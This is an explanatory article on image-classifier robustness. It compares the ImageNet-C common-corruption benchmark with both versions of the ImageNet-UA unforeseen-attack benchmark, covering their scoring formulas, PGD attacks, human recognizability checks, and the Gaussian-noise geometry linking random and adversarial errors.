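# Robustness to unforeseen attacks and robustness to common corruptions: how far one predicts the other

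## What are the two kinds of robustness, and how is each measured?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "black swan" or "espresso maker". Its clean accuracy is the share of undistorted test images that it labels correctly. Its robustness is how much of that accuracy remains when researchers distort the images, which they do in two ways. A common corruption is a distortion, such as noise, blur, snow or JPEG compression, that a script applies without reference to the classifier being tested. An unforeseen attack is a type of distortion that the defender did not use in training and that an attacker tunes against that particular classifier.

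Simulated snow can test either kind of robustness, depending on whether the intensity of each flake is random or chosen by an attacker. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019; figures from the version rewritten in October 2023) compares the two on ResNet-50, a widely used mid-sized network. On a sample of 1,000 test images, the network labelled 75.2% correctly without snow and 74.8% with random snow, so random snow of this kind is nearly harmless. When an attacker adjusted each flake's intensity in the direction that hurt this network most, accuracy on the sample fell to 3.1%, and it is 0.1% in the benchmark's main results. Human raters did far better, labelling 90.0% of the optimized snow images correctly, against 95.4% of clean ones.

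To write the two quantities down, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that the test images come from. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average over a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

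In words: draw a corruption with roughly the frequency it has in the world, apply it, and count how often the label comes out right. For unforeseen-attack robustness, Kaufmann and colleagues use

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S^{A}_{x}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

Here $A$ is a type of attack, such as snow, and $S^{A}_{x}$ is the set of all pictures that the attack can make from $x$ within its distortion budget $\varepsilon$, the maximum size of the distortion. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. So the minimum is 0 if the classifier mislabels even one picture in the set, and 1 otherwise.

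Both expressions average over images and types of distortion, but only the one for unforeseen attacks takes a minimum, over the distortions the attacker can choose. If the random snow comes from the same set that the attacker searches, accuracy on random snow can't be lower than accuracy on the worst snow. This inequality doesn't limit the gap between the two accuracies, and it doesn't imply that models that do well on one also do well on the other.

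(A wrinkle in the notation: Hendrycks and Dietterich also give a formula for adversarial robustness, with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, that describes an attacker who must find one distortion for all images at once, a much weaker opponent. The usual meaning is one distortion per image, which requires the minimum inside, as above.)

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

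ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, usually used in a version with 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to its validation images. The noise corruptions are Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which arises because light is discrete; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper speckle. The blur corruptions are defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital ones are contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption is applied at five severity levels, from barely visible to very strong, which gives 75 distorted versions of the validation set.

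ImageNet-C uses a fixed set of randomly corrupted images. Each image has its own fog cloud, for example, but Hendrycks and Dietterich generated the clouds only once and saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files. (An image with Gaussian noise therefore also has a little JPEG compression.) In the project's instructions, a copy of which is hosted by Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers strongly prefer these saved files to corruptions computed afresh in memory, because the evaluation is then deterministic and every model is tested on the same images. In an attack benchmark, the images depend on the model, so two classifiers under the same snow attack are tested on different snow.

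Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage researchers from training on the 15 corruptions, and ask those who do to say so. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and provide four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a method before testing it on the 15. So the corruptions are in a sense unforeseen as well. They count as "common" because nobody chooses them based on the model being tested.

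For the score, let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, that is, 100% minus its accuracy. The corruption error compares it with the error of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

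On snow, AlexNet's error averaged over the five severities is 86.7%, and ResNet-50's corruption error is 78. Taking 78% of 86.7% gives ResNet-50 an average error of about 67.6%, or an accuracy of roughly 32%. This is far below the 74.8% accuracy on the attack benchmark's random snow, so the two benchmarks clearly use different amounts of snow. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is the average of its corruption errors on snow and the 14 other corruptions.

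Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives the corruptions unequal weights in the mCE. AlexNet mislabels 86.7% of the snow images but only 56.5% of the brightness images, so a point of error on brightness changes the mCE about one and a half times as much as a point on snow. Undoing the division for all 15 corruptions gives ResNet-50 a plain average accuracy of about 39% on ImageNet-C. An mCE of 76.7 is therefore not an error rate, and the mCE and the plain average can in principle rank two models differently.

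A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on clean images tends to make fewer on corrupted ones too, so a lower mCE may partly reflect better clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore offer a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from every term in the numerator and denominator. Snow raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to 67.6%, an increase of 43.7 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 86.7%, an increase of 43.2. ResNet-50's relative corruption error on snow is 101, because snow raises its error by about as much as AlexNet's, even though ResNet-50 classifies snowy images much more accurately. Which of the two measures better represents robustness is partly a matter of taste, but most comparisons use the ordinary mCE.

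### Lp attacks, the search for them, and training against them

Most research on attacks concerns Lp attacks. The attacker adds to the image a perturbation $\delta$, a list with one change for each colour value of each pixel, and must keep the size of that list within the budget. The subscript $p$ fixes how to measure the size:

$$\|\delta\|_{\infty}=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_{2}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^{2}},\qquad \|\delta\|_{1}=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

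An L-infinity budget caps the change to each colour value separately. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced the first version of the attack benchmark, gives the example of a picture in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person can still name the object, but a standard network confidently gets it wrong. L2 and L1 budgets cap a total instead, so the attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it in a few. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An L2 budget of 4,800 allows a change of about 12 in every value, or a change from 0 to 255 in about 350 of them. An L1 budget of 612,000 allows a change of only 4 in every value, or a change from 0 to 255 in 2,400 of them, so it favours a few drastic changes over many slight ones.

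Nobody can check every allowed $\delta$ against a real network, so attackers search, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random $\delta$ within the budget and computes the gradient, with respect to $\delta$, of the network's loss, which is the number that training reduces. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and the attacker takes a small step that way. If the step exceeds the budget, the projection moves $\delta$ back to the nearest allowed point. The attacker repeats this process, typically 50 to 100 times in the 2023 version of the benchmark. (Kaufmann and colleagues print the problem as a minimization of the loss, but it should be read as a maximization if the loss is the ordinary training loss.) PGD requires access to the inside of the network. Kaufmann and colleagues give the attacker that access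 and disallow defences that work by hiding the gradient.

PGD finds a damaging distortion, but not necessarily the worst one, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the bound can be loose. For example, the large model in DINOv2, a family of large vision models that learn from unlabelled images, kept 15.3% accuracy under an L-infinity PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 of the colour range. Combining two stronger searches from the AutoAttack toolkit reduced that to 0.0%. The same two searches reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with adversarial training only from 38.9% to 33.8%. A good PGD score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness when the model has had no adversarial training. This check covered only the L-infinity attack, so it is unknown how far stronger searches would lower accuracy on the snow, wood grain and other attacks that make up the benchmark's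 score.

In adversarial training, the developer runs the attack against the current network at each step and updates the network to label the attacked images correctly. Each update changes the network, so the next step needs new attacks, and searching for them makes training slow. The outcome depends on the type of attack and the budget, so results are always reported with both, as in "L2, $\varepsilon=5$". OpenAI describes adversarial training as a strong defence that uses knowledge of the adversary. In a benchmark of unforeseen attacks, the developer doesn't have that knowledge. A network trained against L2 perturbations, for example, may be tested on snow.

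### ImageNet-UA, twice

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark for robustness to unforeseen attacks, has two versions. Both appeared under the same paper title, but they have less in common than you might expect from that.

Kang, Sun and colleagues presented the earlier one in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Its suite consists of six attacks: L1, Elastic (which warps the image), JPEG (which perturbs the image's compressed code instead of its pixels), Fog, Snow and Gabor (a patterned noise). The test images come from ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth class of ImageNet. Each attack runs at six distortion sizes because, according to OpenAI, too narrow a range can reverse the conclusion about which model is more robust.

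Sizes raise a problem of units, though. A Fog budget of 512 and an Elastic budget of 2 have nothing to do with each other. Kang and colleagues get round this with a reference defender. They define $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$ as the best accuracy that adversarially trained models achieve against attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$, choose the six sizes so that these values fall off in roughly the same way as for the L-infinity attack, and then measure every other model $M$ against the same yardstick:

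$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)},\qquad \mathrm{mUAR}(M)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{A}\mathrm{UAR}(A,M)$$

A UAR near 100 means the model does about as well as a defender who knew which attack was coming. For Snow, the reference accuracies run from 84.0% at the smallest size to 41.2% at the largest, with a mean of 68.2%, so a model with 34% accuracy at every size would get a UAR of 50. For JPEG, the same accuracy would give a UAR of 57 because the reference mean is only 59.4%, largely because even the best defender has just 1.1% accuracy at the largest size. Like the mCE, the UAR divides by another model's result, but its reference is a strong, specialized defender rather than AlexNet, a weak old baseline.

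For the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the earlier measure and rebuilt the suite. They wrote 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and selected eight as the core set: JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. The other 11, including Fog, are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Every attack has the form $x'=A(x,\delta)$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$, and PGD searches over $\delta$. Here $\delta$ holds the settings of a distortion, rather than changes to pixels as in an Lp attack, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far those settings can move.

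In Snow, the settings are the intensities of the individual flakes. Wood overlays concentric rings on the image, and the settings are the inputs to the sine waves that draw them. Pixel divides the image into blocks and controls how strongly each block blurs into its average colour. Elastic shifts each pixel by a small displacement, somewhat smoothed between neighbours. Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons and tunes their fill and borders. Gabor covers parts of the image with patterned noise and optimizes the sparse grid of values that generates it. JPEG again alters the image's compressed code.

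Each attack has a low, a medium and a high distortion level. For Snow these are 10, 15 and 25 in the L2 norm, for Wood 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 in the L-infinity norm. The score, unforeseen adversarial accuracy or UA2, is a plain mean over the set $\mathbf{A}$ of core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Kaufmann and colleagues compute the score separately at each level and report the medium one unless they say otherwise. The score varied little across five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for an L2-trained one. They also checked that the attacks leave the object recognizable, since otherwise a misclassification would not show a lack of robustness. Human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of attacked images on average. The rate was lowest for Glitch, at 80.2%, and raters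 marked another 16.0% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous.

| | Kang and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the score | L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow, Gabor | JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow, Gabor |
| Images | ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
| Distortion sizes | six for each attack, pooled | three for each attack, scored separately |
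| Score | mUAR, relative to adversarial training on each attack | UA2, plain accuracy |
| Meaning of 100 | on average, level with defenders who trained on the attack | no attack ever succeeds |

An mUAR can't be compared with a UA2 or converted into one. A model with exactly 34% accuracy against every attack at every size would have a UA2 of 34 and an mUAR of about 51, purely because of the division in mUAR. Undoing the division would not help much, because the two versions also differ in their attacks, the attack sizes and the number of wrong labels available. In the earlier version, the attack also has to steer each image toward one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. The four attack names that the versions share are slightly misleading too. Snow budgets, for example, run from 0.0625 to 8 in one version and from 10 to 25 in the other, but the two scales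 come from different programs.

UA2 lets the attacker choose the worst distortion of each type, such as the worst snow or the worst wood grain, then averages the results over the eight types. An attacker who could also choose the type would do far more damage. The ResNet-50 with L2 adversarial training at $\varepsilon=5$ has a UA2 of 13.9, but its accuracy against Kaleidoscope is 0.3%, so its accuracy against such an attacker would be 0.3% at most. ImageNet-C similarly averages over types, apart from the weights that AlexNet introduces. So if the two benchmarks disagree about a model, the difference must come from the optimization within each type, or from the types and amounts of distortion.

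## How far do the two benchmarks use the same distortions?

Four of the eight attacks in the 2023 score (JPEG, Elastic, Pixel and Snow) have a counterpart among the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, while the other four (Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Gabor) do not. Kaufmann and colleagues took the idea for JPEG, Pixel and Snow from the common corruptions, as they did for Fog, one of their 11 extra attacks. Elastic looks like the elastic corruption, but they adapted it from an older attack that warps images.

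The overlap was larger in the earlier version of the benchmark. Four of the six attacks that Kang and colleagues score (Elastic, JPEG, Fog and Snow) have counterparts among the common corruptions, so shared distortions make up two thirds of the mUAR, compared with half of UA2.

| Attack | Where it appears | Nearest ImageNet-C corruption |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | scored in both versions | JPEG compression |
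| Elastic | scored in both versions | elastic transformation |
| Snow | scored in both versions | snow |
| Pixel | scored in 2023 | pixelation |
| Fog | scored in the earlier version, extra in 2023 | fog |
| Blur | extra in 2023 | motion blur or Gaussian blur |
| Gabor | scored in both versions | none |
| Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope | scored in 2023 | none |
| L1 | scored in the earlier version | none, though impulse noise is similar |
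| Edge, FBM, HSV, Klotski, Mix, Polkadot, Prison, Texture, Whirlpool | extra in 2023 | none |

Some of these pairings are debatable. Kaufmann and colleagues intend Blur to imitate motion blur, but it uses a Gaussian filter, so its method is closer to the Gaussian blur that ImageNet-C supplies only for tuning. At each step of its search, the L1 attack pushes a few chosen colour values to the end of their range, much as impulse noise does to randomly chosen ones. HSV perturbs an image's hue, saturation and brightness, so it is only loosely related to the brightness corruption.

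The remaining extra attacks have no obvious counterparts in ImageNet-C. Edge perturbs pixels along the outlines of objects, FBM overlays layers of noise, and Klotski shifts blocks of the image. Mix blends in a picture of another class, Polkadot adds coloured circles, and Prison perturbs only the area inside grey bars. Texture whitens everything except outlines, and Whirlpool twists the image.

The overlap covers an even smaller share of ImageNet-C. Eleven of its 15 corruptions, including all the noise and blur, have no counterpart in UA2. Noise and blur account for seven of the 15 terms in the mCE, so a model can lower its mCE considerably by handling them better, but no attack in UA2 directly tests that improvement.

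### Same name, different images

The program that generates ImageNet-C shows which parts of each corruption are random. The machine-learning package YAMLE includes an adapted copy that accepts images of any size and has its own code for motion blur. The settings below are the ones this copy uses for ImageNet-sized images.

To make snow, the program draws a random brightness for every pixel of an empty layer and enlarges the layer so that specks become flakes. It deletes everything below a brightness threshold and smears the remaining flakes into streaks along one random angle. Then it blends the photograph with a pale, greyish version of itself and adds the streaks on top. Only the pattern of flakes and their angle are random. The severity level sets the threshold, the length of the streaks and the pale version's share of the blend, which is 20% at the mildest level and 45% at the strongest.

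The Snow attack of 2023 also begins with randomly placed flakes, but the attacker sets the intensity of each one. In the earlier version, the attacker also controls the direction of the flakes, which can fall at different angles in the same picture. Neither Kaufmann and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues describe any bleaching of the photograph, which is a large part of the snow corruption's effect.

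The two kinds of fog are more closely related, because both come from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard method for drawing clouds. The algorithm starts from the corners of a coarse grid, sets each point between them to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on ever finer grids with smaller offsets. In ImageNet-C, the severity level fixes how much fog to add and how quickly the offsets shrink. In a photograph that contains pure white, the fog reduces the scene's own contrast to 40% at the mildest level and 25% at the strongest. In the Fog attack, the attacker optimizes parameters of the same algorithm, so the fog can be thickest where it most harms the network's performance.

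ImageNet-C saves each photograph at JPEG quality settings of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7, with no randomness, so each photograph has exactly five compressed versions. JPEG describes each small patch of an image as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength, or coefficient, of each pattern. At low quality, coarse rounding removes fine detail. The JPEG attack changes the same coefficients, but the attacker chooses how much to add to or subtract from each one, up to 3/255 at the medium level in 2023. The corruption mostly removes patterns from the photograph, while the attack can also add new ones.

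Pixelation doesn't involve chance either. The program shrinks the photograph to between 60% and 25% of its width and enlarges it again, so the whole image becomes equally coarse, with blocks at most about four pixels wide. The Pixel attack also averages the colour within blocks, but the attacker sets the strength of the effect for each block. The L2 limit applies to all the blocks together, so the attacker can use most of it on the few that affect the network's prediction and leave the rest of the picture sharp.

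The elastic corruption randomly stretches and skews the whole image before shifting individual pixels. At the second severity level, the reference points for the stretch can move by up to a fifth of the image's width. The Elastic attack only shifts individual pixels, and the attacker chooses the shifts.

The images an attack can produce therefore may not include the ImageNet-C images for the corruption of the same name. In principle, a model could do worse on ImageNet-C's snow images than on the attacker's worst snow images, which is impossible when both come from the same set.

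The amounts of distortion differ as well as the methods, and not only for snow. The next table compares their effects on an ordinary ResNet-50. The ImageNet-C figures are calculated from the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich report, by undoing the division by AlexNet's errors. The other two columns show accuracy under the attack with random settings and under the same attack after optimization, both on 1,000 test images. Kaufmann and colleagues don't give the distortion level for this sample, and the accuracies after optimization are higher than in their main results, where accuracy under Elastic, for example, is 4.4%.

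| ResNet-50 accuracy, % | ImageNet-C, average of five severities | Attack with random settings | Optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 32 | 74.8 | 3.1 |
| Elastic | 45 | 62.8 | 22.2 |
| Pixel | 45 | 74.1 | 4.8 |
| JPEG | 53 | 74.3 | 0.0 |

Random settings of the JPEG, Pixel and Snow attacks lower the network's accuracy by about one percentage point at most, from 75.2% on the clean images in this sample. The ImageNet-C corruptions of the same names lower it by between 20 and 45 points. ImageNet-C reduces accuracy by distorting images heavily, while almost all of the damage from these three attacks comes from the choice of settings.

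The visible amount of snow can matter little to a classifier. Kang and colleagues print a picture with random snow next to the same kind of picture with optimized snow. The optimized flakes are fainter, but they make the classifier confidently wrong, while the heavier random snow barely affects it. One example can't establish how often this happens, though it makes sense because the attacker can dim flakes that don't contribute to the error, and random search rarely finds the combination of flakes that causes it. In ImageNet-C, by contrast, a higher severity level generally means more visible distortion.

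### Whether people can still recognize the objects

To check that the objects stay recognizable, Kaufmann and colleagues paid people to label attacked images at the medium distortion level. Four raters saw each image and either picked a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted, and the majority's choice counted. They were told to avoid the "corrupted" option unless it was necessary. The images came from a subset of ImageNet's classes, which the paper describes as 200 classes in one place and 100 in another.

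| Images | Correct label, % | Corrupted or ambiguous, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4 | 4.2 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 |

The plain average of the eight rates for attacked images is 90.8%, slightly below the 91.2% that Kaufmann and colleagues give. The raters marked 4.2% of clean images as corrupted or ambiguous, a higher share than for most of the attacks, so differences of two or three points between attacks probably mean little. The result for Glitch does stand out, however. Some of a classifier's errors on Glitch may come from images that people can't identify either, so a perfect score may be impossible.

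For the other seven attacks, the labels mostly still fit the images, with an average of 92.0% for the four attacks that have a counterpart in ImageNet-C and 92.6% for the three that don't (Gabor, Kaleidoscope and Wood). Excluding Glitch, a difference in how classifiers handle the two groups is therefore unlikely to come from labels that no longer fit.

The human rates aren't a fair target for a classifier, though, because raters knew that one of the options was correct, whereas the classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes. The study also covers only the eight core attacks. Among the extra ones, Mix looks the most doubtful because it blends in an object of another class. ImageNet-C has a similar problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe its corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", and people may also make some of the same errors at the highest severity.

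### Whether overlap makes an attack easier

If robustness to a corruption carried over to the attack of the same name, models might be more accurate on the four shared attacks than on the other four. As a rough check, the table below gives each model's average accuracy on each group, based on the main results of the 2023 version. ConvNeXt and ConvNeXt-V2 are modern convolutional networks, ViT and Swin are transformers, and CutMix is a training method that pastes a piece of one photograph into another.

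| Model | JPEG, Elastic, Pixel, Snow: average accuracy, % | Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Gabor: average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| *Without adversarial training* | | |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 22.1 | 33.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 14.7 | 23.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 12.5 | 22.9 |
| Swin-base | 10.7 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| *With adversarial training* | | |
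| ViT-base, L-infinity, 4/255 | 29.5 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity, 4/255 | 25.7 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2, 5 | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity, 8/255 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

All the models without adversarial training except the ResNet-50 with CutMix, five of the six, do worse on the shared attacks. JPEG is a large part of the reason, because four of the six have 0.0% accuracy against it. The same four have 0.0% accuracy against the ordinary L-infinity attack, and DINOv2's accuracies against the two attacks are close, at 14.3% and 15.3%. For models without adversarial training, the JPEG attack behaves more like an Lp attack than compression. Leaving JPEG out narrows the gap between the two groups, but the same five models still do worse on the other three shared attacks.

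Three of the four adversarially trained models do better on the shared attacks than on the others. JPEG also affects this comparison. The adversarially trained ViT-base has 52.6% accuracy against JPEG, and without JPEG its average on the shared attacks would be 21.8%, about the same as on the others.

Attacks within a group differ far more in difficulty than the groups do. Of the eight attacks, ConvNeXt-V2-large is most accurate against Elastic, at 39.1%, and least accurate against JPEG, at 0.0%. Both attacks have counterparts in ImageNet-C, so whether an attack has a counterpart is a poor guide to how hard it will be.

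Optimization reverses which group of attacks lowers accuracy more. On the sample of 1,000 images, ResNet-50's accuracy with random settings averages 71.5% for the shared attacks and 41.4% for the others. After optimization, it averages 7.5% for the shared attacks and 18.9% for the others. Kaufmann and colleagues compare the effect of their unoptimized attacks to that of common corruptions, but about 90% of the drop these attacks cause in ResNet-50's accuracy comes from the four that ImageNet-C doesn't share. Kaleidoscope alone reduces the model's accuracy to 6.3% without optimization.

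The same reversal appears in the three other models on that sample. One of them, an adversarially trained Swin network, has 17.7% accuracy on the optimized shared attacks and 25.1% on the others. This contradicts the pattern for adversarially trained models in the main results, so that pattern may depend on the distortion level or the model.

The comparison's main weakness is that it depends on the distortion level chosen for each attack. A smaller budget for Snow or a larger one for Wood would change the averages, so the gap between them isn't evidence that overlap makes an attack harder.

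The UAR from the earlier version partly corrects for this, because it compares each model with models trained against the same attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 averages 13.6 on the shared attacks (Elastic 24.9, Fog 15.8, Snow 11.9, JPEG 1.8) and 12.5 on the other two (L1 20.1, Gabor 4.9). With only two attacks on one side, the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that attacks with a counterpart in ImageNet-C are noticeably easier. There is also little reason to expect them to be easier for a network trained on ordinary photographs, which has had no more training on snow than on Gabor noise. Training on augmented images that resemble the test corruptions could change that.

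## Why can a model survive random distortions and fail optimized ones?

Suppose a distortion has many settings, such as the intensity of each snowflake added to a picture, and for every test image, 5% of the combinations of settings make a classifier mislabel the image. Accuracy with random settings is then 95%. An attacker who chooses the settings needs only one bad combination per image, so worst-case accuracy is 0%.

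Let $r(x)$ be the share of settings that make the classifier mislabel image $x$. Accuracy with random settings is 1 minus the average of $r(x)$ over the test images. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly at every setting. If $r(x)$ falls from 5% to 0.1% for every image, accuracy with random settings rises from 95% to 99.9%, but worst-case accuracy stays at 0% because every image still has settings that fail.

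When the failing region covers 5% of the settings, the attacker can find a failing setting without optimizing. The chance that $n$ independent random draws all miss the region is $0.95^n$, so 14 draws have a slightly better than even chance of hitting it, 59 draws have a 95% chance and 90 draws have a 99% chance. If the region covers 0.1% of the settings, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 draws. If it covers one setting in a million, the same chance takes about 3 million draws, and the attacker needs a better search method than random sampling.

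### Random search and gradient search

Kaufmann and colleagues compared two ways to search for settings that cause errors. A randomized grid search, which ran the network 1,000 times per image, left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. Gradient search also needed much less computation if it took the benchmark's usual 50 to 100 steps, even though each step requires a few times as much as running the network once.

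These two numbers limit how large the failing regions can be. If $r(x)$ is 0.3%, the chance of surviving 1,000 draws is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%, so an image that survives them probably has a smaller failing region. The score averages over attacks, so the same reasoning applies to pairs of an image and an attack. If more than about 27% of pairs had failing regions above 0.3%, we would expect random search to push accuracy below 74.1%. So at least about 73% of pairs have regions smaller than 0.3%. Only 7.2% of pairs survive gradient search, so at least 65% must have a failing region, but one that covers less than 0.3% of the settings.

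The 0.3% estimate assumes that each of the 1,000 runs tried an independent setting from the range that gradient search explored, and that both searches used the same images and budgets. A grid search may try only certain values of each setting, in which case the 0.3% is a share of the grid. The estimate also ignores sampling error. It is only an upper limit set by the number of draws, so the true regions could be far smaller.

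Kaufmann and colleagues also don't say which network the numbers come from. It can't be the ordinary ResNet-50 on their sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, because a single random draw already lowers its average accuracy to 56.4%, and the worst of 1,000 draws can't leave it higher. The comparison may come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, because the 7.2% is close to the UA2 of 7.4 that they report for a standard network on that dataset.

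Gradient search finds much more harmful distortions than random sampling does because a distortion has many settings whose small effects add up. In a simplified network, changing any of an image's 150,528 colour values might move the score one point toward or away from the wrong label, depending on the direction of the change. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically around $\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$ points. The gradient gives the harmful direction for every value at once, for a total of 150,528 points. A random draw would have to land 39 standard deviations from the average to reach even a tenth of that. Real networks aren't this simple, which is why PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. With only 100 settings, the optimized total would be 10 times the typical random total instead of 388 times, so a distortion with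 few settings should leave a smaller gap between random and optimized accuracy, other things being equal.

The failing regions also differ between networks. Kaufmann and colleagues optimized snow against ResNet-50 and tested ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a small modern network, on the resulting images. It labelled 65.2% of them correctly, compared with 81.4% on random snow and 0.6% on snow optimized against itself. Some of the damage therefore carries over between networks, but most of it depends on optimizing the snow against the network being tested.

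### Gaussian noise and a flat decision boundary

For Gaussian noise, one can calculate how much closer the optimized error is than the random one. Scale the colour values to run from 0 to 1, and add to each an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation $\sigma$. Near the image there is a decision boundary, where the network's label changes from right to wrong. Suppose that this boundary is flat and lies at L2 distance $d$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rate $p$ and the distance are

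$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33 and the boundary is about 0.23 away. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39. So a network can label 99% of noisy copies correctly and still misclassify an image about 170 times closer to the clean image than those copies are. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 would alter each colour value by about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too little to see.

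Random noise of the same size as the attack would be harmless. If the noise had length 0.3, slightly more than the attacker needs, $\sigma$ would be about 0.0008 and the boundary would be 300 standard deviations away.

Improving accuracy in noise also moves the boundary very little, so a developer could greatly improve the noise score while making attacks hardly any more difficult. Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.31, and reducing it to one in a million increases the distance only to 0.48.

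In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue from this geometry that errors in noise and adversarial examples (images an attacker has slightly altered to cause an error) are one phenomenon. They reason that a flat boundary with the same error rate in noise would put adversarial examples about as close to the original images, so explaining their closeness doesn't require any strange property of neural networks.

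One test of the flat-boundary formula measured the noise level at which a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. The test covered ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most results were close to the formula's predictions. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

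In one example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. From this rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could use any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A prediction from one wrong label can therefore greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

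Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a network mislabels a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an image, and $p$ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. No boundary can keep errors farther away than a flat one does. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searched for the nearest error to each copy with 200 steps of PGD, and found that five networks were already close to this limit. To move errors farther from the noisy copies, a developer would have to reduce the error rate in noise. But the theorem applies only to the noisy copies, while the benchmark's attacks start from clean photographs.

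The connection between the two kinds of robustness did help expose some bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published methods that had seemed to stop attacks only because they made the gradient useless to the attacker. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### Curved boundaries and other distortions

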